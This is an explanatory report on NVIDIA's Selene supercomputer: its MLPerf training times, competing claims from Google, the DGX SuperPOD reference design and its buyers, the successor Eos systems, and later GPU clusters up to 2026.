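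### Selene's times

NVIDIA used Selene for four rounds of MLPerf, from v0.7 in July 2020 to v2.0 in June 2022. Two of the tests were BERT, a language model with about 340 million parameters, and ResNet-50, a network that recognizes objects in photographs. The times below come from NVIDIA's account of v0.7 and its *MLPerf v1.0 Training Benchmarks*, which cite the official entry numbers. "Up to" marks runs for which only the whole machine's size is given.

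| | v0.7 (July 2020) | v1.0 (June 2021) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on Selene | 0.81 min, up to 2,240 GPUs | 0.32 min, 4,096 GPUs | 2.5× |
| BERT on one 8-GPU server | 49 min | 21 min | 2.3× |
| ResNet-50 on Selene | 0.76 min, up to 2,240 GPUs | 0.40 min, up to 4,480 GPUs | 1.9× |
| ResNet-50 on one 8-GPU server | 40 min | 27 min | 1.5× |

In the single-server rows, the number of GPUs stayed at eight, so the speedup of about 1.5 times on ResNet-50 came from better software and the A100's new memory, which was nearly 30% faster. If Selene benefited equally, using more GPUs contributed only another factor of 1.3.

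NVIDIA measured the effect of two of the software changes on the 4,096-GPU BERT run. The larger gain came from CUDA Graphs. Normally a server's main processor sends its GPUs one small operation at a time. When thousands of GPUs share a batch, each has so little to do that it finishes before the next instruction arrives. CUDA Graphs lets the processor send the whole sequence at once, which made the run 1.7 times as fast. SHARP, which sums numbers inside the network switches, gave another 17%.

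Together, these two changes roughly doubled the speed. Without them, the run would have taken about 0.64 minutes, compared with 0.81 the year before. The other improvements, including the use of at least 1.8 times as many GPUs, therefore account for a speedup of only about 1.3 times. This split is approximate. NVIDIA puts its largest per-chip speedup on any test at 2.1 times, slightly below the 2.3 in the table, perhaps because it adjusted for changes to the benchmark.

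In the next round, v1.1 in December 2021, NVIDIA reported that Selene had the fastest times on all eight tests. In v2.0, it was fastest on four of eight.

### Google's competing records

In July 2020, NVIDIA claimed 16 MLPerf records among commercially available systems, eight for the fastest time and eight for speed per chip. Google announced records in the same round on six of the eight tests, including BERT and ResNet-50. Synced (2020) reports that Google used 4,096 of its TPU v3 chips, which it designs for machine learning.

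Both companies were right. Google's large system was the fastest on those six tests, but customers could not buy it. Google had entered it in the research category, so its times did not count against NVIDIA's claim.

NVIDIA also faced less competition among available systems than its number of records suggests. BINUS University's *New Records for AI Training*, a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, lists five other companies in that category: Alibaba, Dell, Fujitsu, Google and Tencent. By Kharya's account, all five submitted results with NVIDIA GPUs, so NVIDIA was competing partly against systems that used its own chips.

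The TPU results also show that peak speed is a poor predictor of training time. Google's system was faster than Selene on BERT despite having a lower peak. Google gave that peak as just over 430 petaflop/s, presumably in 16-bit arithmetic, while Selene's 2,240 GPUs had a dense peak of about 700 petaflop/s.

NVIDIA and Google disagreed in much the same way in June 2021. Kharya told reporters that Selene had "set all eight performance records," again in the available category, according to HPCwire's *Latest MLPerf Results* (2021). Google claimed that its new TPU v4 systems, which it planned to offer to cloud customers later that year, were the world's fastest machine learning supercomputers. It compared its results with those of the fastest rival in any category, "regardless of system size."

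### The cost of a fast time

A company can usually get a faster time by using more chips, even if it uses them inefficiently. One server trained BERT in 21 minutes. For the 2021 record, Selene used 512 times as many GPUs and finished 66 times as fast, so it used almost eight times as much GPU time to train the same model. NVIDIA also trained 3D U-Net, a network that analyzes medical scans, on 100 servers, which was only 9.7 times as fast as using one.

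BERT is too small to keep 4,096 GPUs busy, so this doesn't mean that Selene was poorly designed. The much larger Megatron models kept thousands of GPUs busy because each GPU had far more work to do between exchanges of data. MLPerf's short runs are also a poor test of reliability, which matters a great deal when a job lasts for weeks.

Results per chip come closer to measuring efficiency, but companies have to calculate them, and the method affects the result. NVIDIA claimed the best speed per chip on six of eight tests in v2.0, and noted that this is not a primary MLPerf metric. For BERT and ResNet-50, NVIDIA's notes list an 8-GPU server from Inspur and a Google system with 3,456 chips. Large systems are less efficient per chip, so simply dividing by the number of chips would favor the small server. NVIDIA said it normalized the results for scale, but this requires assumptions.

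Cost and energy are harder to compare because an MLPerf time does not include the price of the system, and Selene's rounds had no power measurements. MLCommons added optional power measurements to the training benchmark only in 2024, according to AIwire (2024).

### Who leads in 2026

NVIDIA still had the fastest times in MLPerf Training v6.1, published in November 2026. Its new Vera Rubin NVL72 led six of the seven tests, according to NVIDIA (2026). The system connects 72 GPUs by NVLink, compared with eight in each of Selene's servers. The seventh test uses DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. The fastest entry on that test had 10,240 GPUs from NVIDIA's previous generation, the GB300. Microsoft Azure entered a system of the same size with the slightly older GB200.

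Vera Rubin trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 4.14 minutes on 1,024 GPUs, while GB300 took 8.03 minutes on the same number. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, adds that going from 256 to 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs cut the time from 16 minutes to about four, nearly the ideal fourfold gain. The largest runs still scale less efficiently, however. In the June 2026 round, 8,192 GB300 GPUs finished the same test in 2.02 minutes, which was four times as fast as the 8.03-minute run with eight times as many GPUs, although the software may have changed between rounds.

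Google remains the main rival with its own chips. Google (2026) published ten results in MLPerf v6.1, some on its seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, and others on NVIDIA GPUs. Schilling (2026) judged in *MLPerf Training v6.1* that Google was keeping pace. Only NVIDIA's chips appeared in all seven tests, so its lead on some of them may be due as much to Google's absence as to speed.

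## How did Selene's design reach customers and lead to Eos?

NVIDIA sold Selene's design as well as its servers. It published the design as a reference design, which is a plan for a system that the publisher has already built and tested. A buyer who follows the plan knows which parts to order and how to connect them, and the supplier's support staff know how the system is built when something breaks. Tierney and colleagues released the first version of the DGX A100 SuperPOD design on May 14, 2020, the day NVIDIA announced its own 140-server cluster. By October 2021 the document was in its 15th version, and its rack drawings were still based on a SuperPOD at NVIDIA.

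### What the design fixed

The document gives switch and cable counts for clusters of 20 to 140 servers. These are the totals for the compute network at four of the sizes:

| Servers | Scalable units | Switches | Cables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 13 | 324 |
| 80 | 4 | 52 | 1,284 |
| 120 | 6 | 152 | 2,884 |
| 140 | 7 | 164 | 3,364 |

NVIDIA advertised this as a "pay-as-you-grow model", in which each block of 20 servers adds a modest cost. That is true up to 80 servers, but going from 80 to 120 adds 50% more servers and nearly triples the number of switches. Each leaf switch has 20 ports facing upwards, so it can connect to at most 20 spine switches. Those have 800 ports in total, enough for 100 servers. A larger cluster needs the third layer of switches, and a buyer who expects to grow that far has to budget for it.

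The design is less specific about storage, setting target speeds but letting the buyer choose the product. For 140 servers, Tierney and colleagues suggest shared storage speeds of 50 GB/s for language models, 140 GB/s for compressed images and 450 GB/s for high-resolution or uncompressed images. Selene's shared file system supplied 1 TB/s to 280 servers, slightly more per server than the highest target.

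The parts list includes 50 racks and 88 power distribution units but gives no figure for total power. At 6.5 kW each, 140 servers could draw up to 910 kW, but the University of Florida's 140-server machine drew 583 kW during its HPL run.

Tierney and colleagues also warn that the document is "not a complete blueprint". Buyers had to arrange their own user accounts, firewalls, backups and disaster recovery. For buyers who wanted more help, NVIDIA sold a packaged version with 20 to 140 servers and 1 to 10 PB of storage, and its staff fitted the system to the site. The servers for the smallest version cost about $4 million at list price.

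### Who built one

Each DGX A100 server adds 992 cores to a TOP500 entry, so the core count shows how large a cluster was when it ran HPL. The server counts and speeds per server in this table are calculated from TOP500 records.

| Machine | Servers | Scalable units | HPL speed per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene, after its expansion | 560 | 28 | 113 teraflop/s |
| Sejong (NAVER) | 280 | 14 | 118 teraflop/s |
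| HiPerGator AI (University of Florida) | 140 | 7 | 123 teraflop/s |
| Cambridge-1 (NVIDIA, in Britain) | 80 | 4 | 121 teraflop/s |
| BioHive-1 (Recursion) | 40 | 2 | 123 teraflop/s |

HiPerGator AI is one full SuperPOD, with 140 servers. Accounts of the machine at NAVER, a South Korean internet company, usually list 140 servers too, but its TOP500 entry has the same core count as the original Selene. NAVER may have bought a second SuperPOD later. Recursion, a drug-discovery company, built a smaller version from two scalable units.

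Cambridge-1, which NVIDIA calls a SuperPOD, has four scalable units, a little over half the number in a full SuperPOD. NVIDIA built the machine for medical research and owns it, so it was not a sale. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, bought 24 DGX A100 servers to extend an existing supercomputer. That is not a whole number of scalable units, and Argonne's system is better described as using the same servers as Selene than as sharing its design.

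All four copies in the table were slightly faster per server than Selene, as smaller clusters usually are. Still, the results are good evidence that other sites could reproduce Selene's arithmetic speed. They provide much less evidence about storage or the all-reduce operations that matter in training, which HPL hardly tests.

Some of these customers bought from NVIDIA again. The University of Florida's entry now lists DGX B200 servers, two generations newer, and Recursion has a second machine with DGX H100 servers.

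### Testing in-house and competing with partners

Bernauer's reason for building Selene was to learn how to improve the product, but Selene also helped with everyday customer support. Charlie Boyle, who ran NVIDIA's DGX business, told HPCwire (2022) that the support team had its own DGX servers but could ask Selene's operators to reproduce problems customers had on large clusters. He said NVIDIA had a system in-house at least as big as almost any customer's. Reproducing problems this way requires the customer to have the same hardware as NVIDIA, which gave the company a reason to sell complete clusters rather than just chips.

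When NVIDIA sells finished clusters, it competes with Dell, HPE, Supermicro and other companies that buy its GPUs to build their own. It also knows more about upcoming GPUs than they do. NVIDIA reduced this conflict by selling the SuperPOD through resellers, but that helps companies that install systems more than those that design their own servers.

The SuperPOD does not seem to have pushed these companies out. By a count of TOP500 entries, 71 of the 100 fastest machines in June 2026 use NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA is the listed manufacturer of only 13, three of which it owns. Some companies are both partners and competitors of NVIDIA. HPE is the listed manufacturer of a Japanese machine made of NVIDIA's DGX systems, and Dell built Israel-1, one of NVIDIA's own clusters. The count leaves out the many commercial clusters whose owners never submit an HPL result, so NVIDIA's share of the whole market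 could be quite different.

### What changed in Eos

NVIDIA announced Selene's successor, Eos, in March 2022, along with the H100, the GPU that followed the A100. NVIDIA planned to build Eos from 576 DGX H100 servers with 4,608 GPUs, only 3% more than Selene had. Nearly all of the improvement therefore had to come from faster chips and a faster network. NVIDIA expected to have Eos running within months, but it first appeared in the TOP500 in November 2023, at number 9.

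The H100 can calculate with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit numbers and double the peak speed. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so software has to keep rescaling data to fit the available range. In *NVIDIA Eos Revealed*, Boyle gave Eos's peak as 18.4 exaflop/s in this format. Selene's advertised peak was 2.8 exaflop/s, which makes Eos look more than six times as fast.

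Both figures assume structural sparsity, but only Selene's is for 16-bit arithmetic. At 16-bit precision, Eos has a peak of about 4.6 exaflop/s for dense matrices, a little over three times Selene's 1.4.

Each InfiniBand port carries 400 gigabits a second, twice as much as on Selene. The GPUs' arithmetic speed more than doubled, so there is less network bandwidth for each operation. The switches also have more ports, and NVIDIA enlarged the scalable unit from 20 servers to 32.

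The most ambitious part of the plan was to extend NVLink beyond the server. HPCwire reported that Eos would have 360 external NVLink switches, which would join the servers in groups of 32. With these switches, 256 GPUs instead of eight would have shared the fast links that tensor parallelism needs.

NVIDIA did not use NVLink to connect servers in Eos. After The Next Platform reported in February 2024 that it had, NVIDIA told the publication that NVLink switches connected GPUs only within each server. Traffic between servers went through 448 InfiniBand switches in three layers.

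NVIDIA gave no reason in its statement, but cost is a plausible one. The Next Platform calculated that the original plan needed 3,524 switch chips, about three for every four GPUs, and knew of no large cloud company that had built such a system. Amazon was instead using NVLink to join 32 GPUs within a rack. NVIDIA later took a similar approach in its own products, such as the 72-GPU racks that led MLPerf in 2026.

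### Two machines called Eos

In November 2023, NVIDIA announced an MLPerf record on "Eos", which it said had 10,752 H100 GPUs, more than twice the planned number. Three months later, the company published a video tour of Eos that put the number at 4,608. The Next Platform concluded that NVIDIA had taken more than half of the machine apart, perhaps to sell the scarce GPUs to customers.

There were two Eos systems. NVIDIA updated Boyle's post on February 19, 2024, to clarify that the 10,752-GPU machine was a separate "sister" system, and The Next Platform published a correction, *A Tale Of Two Nvidia Eos Supercomputers*. Data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing for AI, links the name Eos-DFW to CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs. DFW is the airport code for Dallas–Fort Worth, so the larger Eos was probably in a CoreWeave data center in Texas, and NVIDIA may have been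 a tenant there rather than the owner.

The MLPerf run trained a 175-billion-parameter model based on GPT-3 on a billion tokens in 3.9 minutes. This is a small part of a full training run, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 itself on about 300 billion tokens. Each GPU did about 420 teraflop/s of useful work, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. The figure for MT-NLG's training on 420 of Selene's servers was about 85 teraflop/s per GPU, although a benchmark lasting a few minutes is easier to tune than a run lasting weeks.

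In June 2024, NVIDIA submitted a larger run with 11,616 H100s, which took 3.4 minutes. It used 8% more GPUs and was about 15% faster, so some of the improvement probably came from software.

### How much of Eos ran HPL?

The TOP500 lists the smaller Eos, but the entry does not seem to cover all 4,608 GPUs. It lists 485,888 cores, of which 439,296 are on GPUs. An H100 has 132 of the units that TOP500 counts as cores, which gives 3,328 GPUs, or 416 servers. The remaining 46,592 cores also correspond to 416 servers, because each server has two 56-core Intel processors. Those 416 servers would make up exactly 13 scalable units of 32 servers.

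The size of the problem also fits this calculation, because owners normally fill as much memory as they can. TOP500 (2026) lists 5,484,544 equations, so the coefficients take up 241 TB. That would fill 90% of the memory of 3,328 GPUs with 80 GB each, but only 65% of the memory of 4,608.

The Next Platform reached a slightly lower estimate, about 3,160 GPUs, by dividing the entry's 64-bit peak of 188.65 petaflop/s by the peak that NVIDIA had announced for each H100. The two estimates would agree if the GPUs in the HPL run had a peak 5% lower than announced. The core count is the better guide because, unlike peak performance, it does not change with clock speed.

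Eos reached 121.4 petaflop/s, almost twice Selene's result, with a quarter fewer GPUs. NVIDIA left 160 of Eos's 576 servers out of the run. At the same speed per server, all 576 would have reached about 168 petaflop/s. It is unclear why NVIDIA left the 160 out. They may not have been ready, or researchers may have been using them.

### Clusters since Eos

Eos had fallen to 12th place in the TOP500 by November 2024 and to 23rd by June 2026. 翁 (2026) reports in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that a new South Korean machine entered at number 12 in November 2026, so Eos has probably dropped at least one more place.

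NVIDIA has two other H100 clusters on the June 2026 list. Israel-1, at number 59, connects its servers with NVIDIA's Spectrum-X Ethernet instead of InfiniBand. Taipei-1, at number 97, uses DGX H100 servers and InfiniBand, like Eos. For MLPerf in June 2025, NVIDIA used two newer clusters, Tyche and Nyx, with GPUs from its Blackwell generation, which followed the H100.

At least one customer now has a faster SuperPOD on the TOP500 list than any of NVIDIA's own. SoftBank's CHIE-4 in Japan is two places above Eos, with 135.4 petaflop/s. Its core count is consistent with 511 DGX B200 servers, or 4,088 GPUs, slightly fewer than Selene had. The list no longer supports Boyle's claim about having bigger systems in-house, though the claim may still be true because NVIDIA does not submit every cluster.

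The scalable units have also grown. NVIDIA's design for the DGX B300, a later Blackwell server, has 64 servers in each unit. In October 2025, the drug company Eli Lilly announced a B300 SuperPOD with 1,016 GPUs in 127 servers, one server short of two full units. Another version uses racks of GB200 chips, and NVIDIA specifies 1.2 MW of power for each of its scalable units, nearly as much as the 1.3 MW that the whole original Selene drew during its HPL run. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced a SuperPOD made of its newer Vera Rubin racks.

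Selene has few GPUs compared with current machines. JUPITER in Germany, number 5 in the TOP500, has about 23,500 NVIDIA GPUs judging by its core count, five times as many as Selene's 4,480. The largest commercial clusters are much bigger, and most are not on the list. Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, already had about 200,000 GPUs in mid-2025, 45 times as many as Selene, and each was several times as fast as one of Selene's. The largest clusters of 2026 have at least that many GPUs.

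Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers*, explains the low turnover in the November 2026 TOP500 by noting that much new hardware now goes into AI data centers. 翁 reports Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI chips together have the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. By 16-bit peak speed, Selene equals about 1,400 H100s, or roughly one ten-thousandth of that total.
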